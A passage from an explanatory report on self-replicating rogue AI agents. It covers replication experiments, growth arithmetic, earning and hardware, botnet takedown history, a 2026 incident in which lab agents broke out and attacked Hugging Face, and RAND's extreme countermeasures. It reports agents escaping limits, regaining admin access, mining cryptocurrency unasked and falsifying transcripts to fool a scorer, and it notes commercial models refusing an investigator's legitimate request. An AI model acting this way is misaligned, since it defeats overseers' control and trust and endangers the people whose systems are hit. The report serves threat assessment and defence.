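|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, early study | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | Direct access to the hardware | 50% and 90% of ten trials | Finding a machine and getting in |
| Fudan University, 2025 | 32 AI systems | Direct access to the hardware | 11 systems replicated; Qwen2.5-32B in 70% of trials | Finding a machine and getting in |
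| RepliBench, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Varied, with each task set up separately | Above 50% pass@10 on 15 of 20 task families | Doing all the steps in one run |
| Palisade (Air and colleagues), closed models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 | A named target with a planted weakness | 81%, 33% and 6%, without refusals | Obtaining and copying their own weights; finding targets; defended machines |
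| Palisade (Air and colleagues), open model | Qwen3.6-27B | A named target with a planted weakness | 33%, without refusals; one chain of three hops | Finding targets; defended machines |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model that fits on one chip | One machine inside a network where every machine had a planted weakness | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines, on average, in seven days | Rare targets; active defence; a full model on every machine |
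| Zhou and Freeman, larger model | GLM-5.2 | One of eight imitation Android devices, with no logins | All eight devices in four of five trials | Copying its own weights; logins; real devices |
| Zhou and Freeman, small models | Open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer | One of eight imitation Android devices, with no logins | None completed the sequence | Putting the steps together; logins; real devices |

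## Whether a rogue population would grow or shrink

Agents that can copy themselves will still die out if people remove copies faster than the agents make them. The experiments so far have measured only the creation of new copies, and only on easy targets.

The addition rate is the share of the population that agents add in a day, and the removal rate is the share that disappears. If both stay constant, the population changes exponentially:

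*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × e^((addition rate − removal rate) × *t*)

The time a population takes to double, or to halve if it is shrinking, is 0.693 divided by the difference between its replication and removal rates. If every agent has the same risk of removal each day, the daily removal rate is one divided by the average lifespan in days, so agents that last 30 days on average are removed at a rate of 3.3% a day.

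### Agents that pay their way

An agent that rents its hardware can add copies only as fast as it saves money:

addition rate = (income − running cost) / cost of setting up a copy

In a hypothetical example, an agent earns $3 an hour, its hardware costs $2 an hour, and a new copy costs $500 to set up. The agent saves $24 a day, or 4.8% of the cost of a copy. Small changes in its earnings or hardware costs determine whether the population grows.

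| Income per hour | Mean life | Added per day | Removed per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 30 days | 4.8% | 3.3% | Doubles in about 47 days |
| $3.00 | 15 days | 4.8% | 6.7% | Halves in about 37 days |
| $2.50 | 30 days | 2.4% | 3.3% | Halves in about 74 days |

If competition from legal firms lowers the agent's income by 50 cents, or a sixth, its savings fall by half because the rent stays the same (last row).

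An average agent has to save enough to pay for a replacement before somebody removes it. At $24 a day, that takes just under 21 days. An agent that lasts 30 days saves $720, which is more than enough, but one that lasts 15 days saves only $360.

The formula assumes that the agents pool their money, which favors growth. Suppose each agent must instead save its own $500 and loses its savings when it is shut down. With a mean life of 30 days, about half the agents last the 21 days needed to pay for one copy, a quarter last long enough for a second, an eighth for a third, and so on. These fractions add up to one, so the average agent leaves only one copy, and the population holds steady instead of doubling in 47 days. Pooling would avoid this, but it would also give investigators a single shared account to look for.

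Growth would also slow as the agents competed with each other for work. In the example, the population stops growing when income falls to about $2.69 an hour, because an agent then earns just enough in its 30-day life to pay for one replacement. If every thousand more agents lowered hourly income by ten cents, growth would stop at roughly 3,000 agents. Agents that can spread by copying only their instructions have almost no set-up cost, so they would reach such a limit sooner, but the limit would still depend on how much money there was to earn.

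### What agents can earn

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

An agent that fails 97.5% of the time could still make a profit if attempts are cheap. Suppose a project pays $200 and an attempt takes two hours on hardware that rents for $2 an hour. The average attempt would earn $5 and cost $4, a profit of 50 cents an hour. But clients leave reviews, and a freelancer who botched 39 jobs out of 40 would soon stop getting any. The agent would have to look for jobs it could do reliably, or keep changing its identity.

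Running a business requires different skills. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation from the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried it. But in its worst run, the model finished with less than $500. An agent that paid for its hosting from its earnings might not survive a run like that, because missing a bill could get it shut down.

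In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small automated store for real customers in its office for about a month in 2025. The store lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into discounts. These results are weak evidence of what an agent could earn today, because newer models are much better at long tasks. They do suggest that an agent's income would be irregular, which the growth formula does not include.

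Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, came closer to the scenario. Its agents could raise money by issuing digital tokens, pay for hosting and, if they did well, produce modified offspring. Many of the token buyers were presumably speculators, so the experiment is better evidence that software can hold and spend money than that an agent can support itself by working. None of these four projects produced an agent that paid for its hosting from ordinary work and had enough left over for a copy.

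Rogue agents might earn more from crime. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. A machine that rents for $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, so if rogue agents took all of that money and spent it on rent, they could keep about 950,000 machines running. With 1% of it, they could run about 9,500. The upper figure is a very rough limit. It could be too high because criminals don't keep everything their victims lose, or too low because many victims never report the crime, most live outside the United States, and AI could make fraud more common. It also doesn't show how fast the population could grow to that size.

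### Renting, buying or seizing computers

Renting is the simplest way to get hardware. Air and colleagues put the rent for the two data-centre chips that run Qwen3.5-122B at $5 to $8 an hour, and for the single chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2. The $2 in the example would cover the rent for the smaller model. An agent earning $3 an hour would lose at least $2 an hour running the larger one. An agent with many customers could earn more, because one machine can handle several conversations at once, but finding those customers would then be the hard part.

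A rogue population that rents its computing also depends on companies that can refuse its business. Ten thousand agents, each paying $2 an hour, would need $175 million of computing a year, and providers would need enough free chips to supply it. Any shortage would raise the rent and lower the addition rate for every agent.

An agent that buys hardware doesn't have to rent it from a provider, but each copy becomes expensive. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and uses ten cents of electricity an hour. An agent earning $3 an hour would save nearly $70 a day, so it would have to last about 144 days to buy a machine for one copy. It would also need a person to receive the machine and plug it in, and that person might find out who the customer was.

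An agent that seizes computers doesn't need savings, and how fast it adds copies depends on how often it finds and takes over a suitable machine. The supply of such machines is limited but growing. Air and colleagues point out that both of the smaller Qwen models that replicated can fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, so some gaming computers could host them, in addition to data-centre servers. But a gaming computer's owner tends to notice when it slows down, and to switch it off at night.

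Cheap household devices are far more numerous but much weaker. The 15 Android TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman combined cost about $55 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, so about $825 of hardware produced 0.39 tokens a second. A rogue agent that hijacked the boxes wouldn't pay for them, but it would have to capture and keep control of all 15.

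### When cooperation changes the arithmetic

In the formulas so far, a population of ten agents grows at the same percentage rate as a population of ten thousand. That may be wrong if agents help each other to spread. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) worked out what would happen if larger groups were better at spreading.

The idea comes from ecology. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to a toxic silver solution survived longer in a group than alone. When the benefit of being in a group is strong enough, a population shrinks below a certain size and grows above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

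Crawley and Tanaka begin with agents that work alone. During each interval, every agent tries once to add new members and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds *κ* (kappa) members on average, and the population loses a share *μ* (mu) of its members. So in each interval

change in *N* = *N* × (*κq* − *μ*)

and the population grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. If a success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear in each interval, *q* has to be above 20%. Starting with more agents makes no difference, because additions and losses rise together. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate in the Palisade tests would clear this bar, but *q* also includes the chance of finding a target in the first place, which those tests left out.

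In the cooperative version, all *N* agents work on one shared attempt per interval. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. The population now grows when *p*(*N*) exceeds *μ*/*κ*. Since *p*(*N*) rises with the number of agents, a population can grow just because it is large.

To find out how fast *p*(*N*) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies the number of paths by a branching factor *B*, so the work of searching grows exponentially with depth. They then assume that each small increase in depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed, at a rate *ρ* (rho). Put together, these assumptions mean that the probability of failure falls as a power of the useful work done, *C*(*N*). In the main version of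 the theory, twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, which gives

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*), with *β* = *ρ* / ln *B*

Here *p*₀ is the success probability that somebody has measured with *N*₀ agents, and *β* (beta) is the gain from collaboration. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ* gives the critical population size:

*N*crit = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *μ*/*κ*))^(1/*β*)

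In their worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and *β* is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 raises its success rate only to about 12%. The critical size is

16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

If a laboratory tested 16 of these agents, their population would be bound to shrink, but a group of 500 would be expected to grow, even though each agent was no more capable.

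A population just above the threshold would grow slowly. If each success added one agent per member and a fifth of the agents were lost each interval, a population of 100 would shrink by about 4% per interval on average, while one of 1,000 would grow by about 2% and one of 10,000 by about 8%.

These figures are averages, and most populations would do worse than the average because the shared attempt either succeeds for every agent or fails for every agent. At the critical size, it succeeds in two intervals out of ten. Each success multiplies the population by 1.8 and each failure multiplies it by 0.8, so two successes and eight failures leave it at 1.8² × 0.8⁸, or about 54%, of its starting size. The average stays level only because a few very lucky populations grow enormously. With the same numbers, a population with ordinary luck would need nearly 7,800 agents to grow. Agents could depend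 less on luck by splitting into separate teams, but each team would be smaller and less likely to succeed.

### How far to trust the critical size

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim to know whether any existing population is near a threshold. Their best evidence for *β* is a set of OpenAI results with 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The fitted *β* ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. If everything else in their example stays the same, the critical size ranges from about 90 to about 1,800 agents. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the agents in the test attacked software but didn't have to set up new agents.

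The critical size is just as sensitive to defence. If the population lost 25% of its agents in each interval instead of 20%, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. Raising the success rate of the 16 agents from 10% to 12% would cut it from 463 to about 240. A cap on training compute might limit each agent's capability, but it would not limit how many agents a company runs together.

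The theory also assumes that each agent's risk of removal stays the same however many agents there are. That seems unlikely, because a larger population is easier to notice and gives people more reason to hunt it. In the example, 2,000 cooperating agents succeed 24% of the time. If a population of that size attracted enough attention to lose 25% of its members each interval, it would shrink and settle somewhere between 463 and 2,000, unless bad luck took it below the lower threshold.

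Running out of targets would have a similar effect. A population of ten thousand agents succeeds 28% of the time, but if most of the easy machines were already taken and a success added only 0.6 agents per member, the population would gain an average of 17% per interval and lose 20%. Crawley and Tanaka mention both complications as possible extensions but model neither.

They do examine what happens if large groups cooperate badly. If useful work levels off because of a bottleneck, such as a single agent having to check everyone's work, the critical size rises to about 550 in one version of the example. If *β* is below about 0.026, there is no critical size and every population declines. One of the five estimates from SEC-Bench Pro falls below that value. If adding agents to a large group reduces its useful work, there are two thresholds, and only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.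 However, agents could avoid the upper threshold by leaving some members idle or working in separate groups.

If a rogue population can grow only above a critical size, the most dangerous escapes would be large ones. Segerie argues that agents need to survive in only one place to spread again, but this assumes that a lone survivor can multiply. If agents must cooperate to multiply, a handful of survivors would dwindle, and so would most small escapes. But if a company ran thousands of agents together, the population that escaped could start above the critical size. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem in 2026, according to Crawley and Tanaka, while its published multi-agent cybersecurity results cover no more than 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and re-estimate the critical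 size for each new model. This is sensible even if their formula is wrong, because it would produce the data needed to replace it.

### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

The most alarming growth figure comes from a simulation in which Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade Research built the public simulator from the success rates and copying times it had measured, and each simulated copy can go on to make more.

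Simple arithmetic gives almost the same result. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's experiment. If every agent makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round, doubling every 53 minutes. After 16 rounds, one agent has become about 13,300.

The simulator has an unlimited supply of targets. At the same pace, there would be more than two trillion copies after 36 hours, or nearly 300 for every person alive, so real targets would run out well before the end of the second day. Palisade's researchers stress that the result is an upper limit, since real agents would face better defences and have to find their own targets.

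The figure of 13,000 copies after twelve hours should also be discounted because it assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. If the original Opus kept succeeding in 81% of attempts and the Qwen copies in 19%, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. For every copy to be as capable as Opus, somebody would first have to steal the weights of Opus or release a model as good.

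Search time matters even more. Suppose an agent needs about 35 days to find each usable server. At an 81% success rate, the population would add 2.3% a day, but if each copy lasted 30 days on average, it would also lose 3.3% a day. The population would then halve every ten weeks, although the same agent's population doubled every 53 minutes in the simulator. If the search were ten times as fast, the population would double about every three and a half days. Until somebody measures the search time, we can't even tell from Palisade's success rates whether a real population would grow.

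### A doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman expect much slower growth than in the simulator. They write that the population of an AI worm on household devices might take days to double. Nobody has yet built such a worm, so this is a projection.

The estimate is plausible given the little evidence available. The Toronto worm went from one foothold to about 20 copies in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half. It had easy targets and better hardware than TV boxes, so a worm on household devices would probably spread more slowly. But the Toronto worm's growth must have slowed as it ran out of new machines.

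With a doubling time of three days, reaching 13,000 copies would take about six weeks. That gives people far more time to react than twelve hours, but it is still fast for a government or a hospital. If three days is the doubling time before any losses, defenders can shrink the population by keeping the average copy's lifetime below about 4.3 days. The Korea Times reports the same condition in general terms, saying that the network can keep growing if the compromised devices infect enough others.

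A copy spread over several devices may not last that long. Suppose each of the 15 TV boxes stays under the worm's control for 30 days on average, and losing any one of them stops the model. The first loss would then come after about two days. The worm could keep spare boxes to replace lost ones, but it would have to capture more than 15 boxes for every working copy, and the model would have to direct some of the repairs while generating 0.39 tokens a second.

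Counting the devices an AI has spread to can overstate its population. Crawley and Tanaka count a new system as a member only when it can help add others. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout Zhou and Freeman's eight-device test because its 744 billion parameters made it too large for the devices. It left only a much weaker model on each device, so by Crawley and Tanaka's definition the population almost certainly stayed at one, and switching off that server would have ended the spread.

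Household devices gave older botnets plenty of targets. Mirai, which caused large internet outages in 2016, ran on ordinary routers and cameras with several kinds of chip. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who helped to write a study of Mirai, told Bonifacic that people had to do more work for each new kind of chip before it could spread there. An AI worm that did this work itself would run out of targets later than Mirai did, although Bailey didn't think the Anthropic experiments had demonstrated this convincingly. He expects AI to change "the economics between attackers and defenders" more than the nature of the attacks. In the growth equation, cheaper attacks would raise the addition rate, and defenders using the same tools to find and clean infected devices would raise the removal rate.

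## Whether people could find and remove rogue agents

The removal rate in the growth equation depends on what people can do about agents already at large. People have to detect the agents and stop most of them, and getting rid of them for good requires eliminating every copy. People have often detected ordinary malware and brought it under control, but they have rarely eliminated every copy.

To suppress rogue agents, meaning to stop most of them, people only have to remove copies faster than the agents make them. Eradicating them, so that none are left, is far harder. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and a search has the same chance of missing each one. A search that misses one copy in ten shrinks the population by 90%. To have an even chance of removing every copy, it could miss only about one in 14,400. Real searches also tend to miss whole groups of machines, such as those whose owners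 never update them, so repeating the same search may not help much.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. A contained AI may still exist, but it can't operate freely. If people lift the restrictions before neutralising it, it can do so again. Even neutralising every agent would leave any published weights in circulation.

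### What happened to three botnets

Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers, although Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier. Infected machines regularly contacted certain web addresses for orders. In February 2009, security companies, researchers and internet registries formed a working group that took over many of those addresses, so that the machines contacted the group's servers instead, a technique called sinkholing. Within months the worm's makers had lost most of their control over it, and they eventually abandoned it.

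Well over six million machines were still infected with Conficker in 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. The working group considered its inability to clean them its biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found nearly a million still infected six years after the sinkholing (*Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, 2015). Asghari said these machines "might remain infected forever", according to Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed*.

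Asghari and colleagues also compared clean-up rates between countries. At the median rate, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, so an average infection lasted a little over two years. If a rogue agent's copies lasted that long, each could copy itself just once every two years and their number would hold steady. Australia, Germany and Ireland had run national programmes to help people clean their computers, but The Register (2015) reported that the researchers found no evidence that these had worked. The decline may have happened because people were replacing old computers or upgrading Windows.

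These figures probably understate what people could do about an active threat. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers left the infected machines alone because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous enough to justify the effort. However, neglected machines also get infected with other malware. The Register reported that about 284,000 of the Conficker machines also carried GameOver Zeus.

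GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal banking passwords, is a good example of a successful takedown. It appeared in 2011 and grew to between 500,000 and a million computers. In June 2014 the FBI, police forces from more than ten countries and several security companies seized control of it. About six weeks later the US Justice Department reported that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active infected computers, but that the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. By then criminals were already distributing a new version.

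Mirai spread much faster. It appeared in August 2016, infected nearly 65,000 routers, cameras and other devices in its first 20 hours, and peaked at about 600,000 that November. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again within minutes if the owner had not changed the factory password. US investigators identified the three people who wrote Mirai, and they pleaded guilty in December 2017. But one of them had already published the code, and other people were still building botnets from it in 2025.

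### Why these methods may not work on agents

The takedowns of Conficker and GameOver Zeus worked by cutting infected machines off from the people who gave them orders. An ordinary bot is mostly harmless without orders, so defenders could neutralise hundreds of thousands of machines without cleaning each one. An agent that carries its own model doesn't need orders, so cutting it off from other agents might stop them cooperating but wouldn't stop it working on its own. Defenders would have to deal with every machine separately, which went badly with Conficker.

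The older method would still work on agents that depend on a model running elsewhere, such as those in Anthropic's eight-device test or those that use a commercial model through an account.

Agents could also change in response to defenders. Conficker's makers released new versions when the working group began to block their addresses. After its makers abandoned it, the worm's code stayed the same, but it still outlasted years of clean-up. An agent could make its own updates. The Toronto worm learned about newly discovered flaws from published security warnings, and instructions for removing a rogue agent would probably be just as public, so the agent could read them too.

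But an AI agent is much harder to overlook than a worm. Conficker took up less than a megabyte, while even a compressed model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes, tens of thousands of times as much. The model also needs a powerful chip. A 400-watt graphics card running all day uses nearly ten kilowatt-hours, about a third of an average American home's daily electricity use. The owner might notice the noise, the heat, the slow computer or the higher electricity bill. Conficker's victims had no such clues, which is one reason their computers stayed infected for so long.

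The most capable agents would be the easiest to look for, because most of the hardware that can run them belongs to companies with staff who monitor it. Smaller models could run on gaming computers and other private machines, which have no such staff.

A dormant copy uses storage but no processing, so it gives few signs of its presence, and nobody could be sure of having removed every copy. But a dormant copy can't earn money, spread or attack anything until it starts running again. People could therefore suppress rogue agents without removing every dormant copy, as long as they kept looking for copies that had restarted.

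### How long it took to notice in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of people trying to detect and stop AI agents acting outside their intended limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

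There had been signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, according to OpenAI's August report, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents knocked out an internal software server, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it.

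OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through another weakness in the same kind of server. Managers responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

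Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several signals that together pointed to an intruder. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model was responsible.

The following day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems. While investigating the alert on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised that its agents were probably the attackers. Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's computers.

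By then most of the activity had stopped. METR found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but did not know why so many ended at once. Its end is therefore poor evidence that defenders could have stopped it. OpenAI could shut down the models, but Hugging Face could only remove them from its own systems. Every victim of a truly rogue population would have the same limit.

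Cleaning up was difficult even inside OpenAI, which was searching its own computers with its own records to guide it. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The next day responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but it says it then found another version in use and shut that down on 29 July.

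AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The first commercial models it tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Anthropic later used in its worm test. AI made the investigation faster, but the agents still had about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to a summary of a later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

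Records of what agents have done may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than security staff. Even so, investigators will need separate records to check an agent's own transcript against.

Detection was faster in the case of an AI agent developed by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. During training, the agent began using the researchers' chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Its network traffic set off security alerts, which the researchers at first treated as an ordinary security problem. By contrast, an agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June, but this came to light only in August. Unusual traffic on a closely monitored network is much easier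 to notice than an ordinary-looking visit to a public website.

None of these incidents involved a self-sustaining population, so nobody had to find independent copies. METR concluded in May 2026 that agents inside AI companies could start operating without authorisation but could not keep doing so. The incidents show how people might miss the start of an outbreak, but provide almost no evidence of how well they would handle an established one.

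Knowing who is responsible would also matter to governments. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. During the real attack in July, the victim published an account before anyone knew whose agents were involved. A government that blamed a foreign state in the meantime could have started a second crisis.

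### Checking customers and cutting connections

Cloud companies could make it harder for agents to rent computers by checking their customers' identities, as banks do. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024. An agent would then need a stolen identity or a person willing to open an account for it. If a provider discovered one such account, it could look for others with the same payment details and close them together. The checks would have no effect on agents running on stolen or privately owned machines, and agents could look for providers in countries without such checks. They would help most against agents that pay to rent computers, like the one in Segerie's essay.

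Once agents are loose, people could disconnect the computers the agents use. Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of response. The lowest covers measures such as isolating systems or shutting down a single data centre. The middle level includes shutting down whole cloud regions and parts of the network. At the highest level, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

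Gruetzemacher recommends automatic shut-offs for accidents, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. These would suit AI laboratories. A rule that stopped any test in which agents scanned the internal network would have halted the OpenAI test on 27 June without waiting for a person to decide. It would also interrupt some harmless tests, but restarting a test takes far less work than investigating a break-in. For an AI that actively resists control, he prefers deliberate steps that people reverse only after checking that the threat has gone.

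Disconnecting computers works best when people know where the agents are. Gruetzemacher thinks a swarm of fairly unsophisticated replicating agents spread across cloud servers and consumer devices would be hard to eradicate because there would be so many of them in so many places. Closing a cloud region would stop the agents there, but not a copy on somebody's gaming computer. He also warns that dormant copies could restart when people restored the network.

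He thinks the only sure way to prevent this is to keep some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would also give people nearly complete confidence, but he doubts anyone would do something so expensive unless the damage were already close to existential. If the agents mostly commit fraud, it would make much more sense to tolerate a few survivors and keep removing them.

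### RAND's study of extreme measures

Governments might consider more drastic measures if a rogue AI threatened humanity as a whole. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, assesses three: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed the rogue AI was already spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat, so some of his doubts about stopping it do not apply to weaker agents.

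The United States would create the electromagnetic pulses by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. The pulses could damage electronics and power grids over a wide area, but the strongest effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside. A windowless building with metal siding could reduce the strength of the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be similarly protected.

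Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions might damage the power grid more than the computers running the AI. People would then have damaged infrastructure they needed to fight it, while a capable AI could restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option and should be a last resort at most. If people know which computers the AI is using, cutting power to the buildings that house them would do far less harm.

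An internet shutdown could slow the spread of rogue agents and make it harder for them to cooperate. One of the three methods Vermeer examines is to stop routing traffic between networks, which would require control of nearly all the major companies that carry it, many of them outside the United States. Another is to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's central servers are based in the United States. But most name lookups would keep working for up to a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

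The remaining option is to disconnect the internet physically. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private links and smaller networks would remain. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible with today's infrastructure.

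He concludes that all three methods might contain a rogue AI but would not eradicate it. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organising that work without the internet would be much harder. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out who was responsible partly by exchanging information about stolen credentials, and the clean-up depended on staff being able to reach the affected machines. An internet shutdown might also stop owners from downloading the software they need to remove an agent.

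The study's third option is to release two kinds of AI tools against the rogue agents. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that rogue agents need. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the agents and delete them. Defenders could run their tools on whole data centres, while the rogue agents would have to use whatever computing power they could find. But a tool might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

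Digital vermin would create much the same problem they were meant to solve, since people would have to remove them afterwards. Even a tool that deleted only rogue agents would have to enter other people's computers without permission, and a mistake could damage thousands of them. More limited tools carry less risk. For example, an internet provider could use AI to identify and warn customers whose machines seem to host an agent, and a company could use AI to search its own network. Both would help suppress rogue agents, but neither would remove them from machines whose owners refused to cooperate or never read the warning.

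Vermeer suggests that the options might work better together, and that planning with other countries in advance would allow coordinated local responses with less collateral damage. He still concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so people should concentrate on preventing one. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the study for RAND, is more hopeful about preparation. He argues that stronger security and better emergency shut-offs could let people recover, at great cost, from some situations that would otherwise be unrecoverable.

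## How much harm a surviving population would do

How much harm a population of rogue agents would do if people couldn't get rid of it depends on what the copies do and whether people can undo it. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that the useful question about an AI takeover of the internet was what "take over" would mean in practice. It could mean three very different things. The agents might be a lasting nuisance, like the malware and fraud people already put up with. They might severely damage the internet and the services that depend on it, and people would recover at great cost. Or people might permanently lose control, with AI deciding what happens to them.

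### A lasting nuisance

Rogue agents that can replicate need to meet only two more conditions to become a nuisance. They have to add copies about as fast as people remove them, and they have to do something harmful, such as fraud, extortion or selling access to hijacked machines. Anthropic expects agents to at least partly meet these conditions. In its October post, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, it predicted "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of it outside human control.

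People already live with botnets, which are similar to a surviving population of rogue agents. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. According to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on Amodei's warning, the operators sold access to the devices and used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks.

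The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That was roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP, a large sum but one the country absorbed. The estimate is rough, as the wide range suggests. If rogue agents raised these costs by a tenth, they would add about $6 billion to $11 billion a year in the United States alone. Some of that harm would occur even without replication, because criminals can run the same models and would rob some of the same victims.

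Even self-replicating software that is only a nuisance can cause serious disruption for weeks. In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm that locked computers for ransom, disrupted hospitals across England's National Health Service. Infosecurity Magazine's *WannaCry Cost NHS £92 Million* reports that the health department put the cost at £92 million, with more than 19,000 appointments and operations cancelled. The department called its figures broad estimates. TechRadar's *WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92m* reports that £72 million of that went on computer support in the two months after the attack, and only £19 million was for lost patient care.

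A study of hospital records produced a lower figure for lost care. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, and valued their lost activity at £5.9 million. It found no increase in deaths, though it called deaths a crude measure of harm to patients. Hospital records also miss some effects elsewhere. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) notes that some hospitals couldn't contact social services, which could have delayed patients' discharge. The two estimates of the care lost that week differ threefold, and neither is complete.

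### Severe damage to the internet and what depends on it

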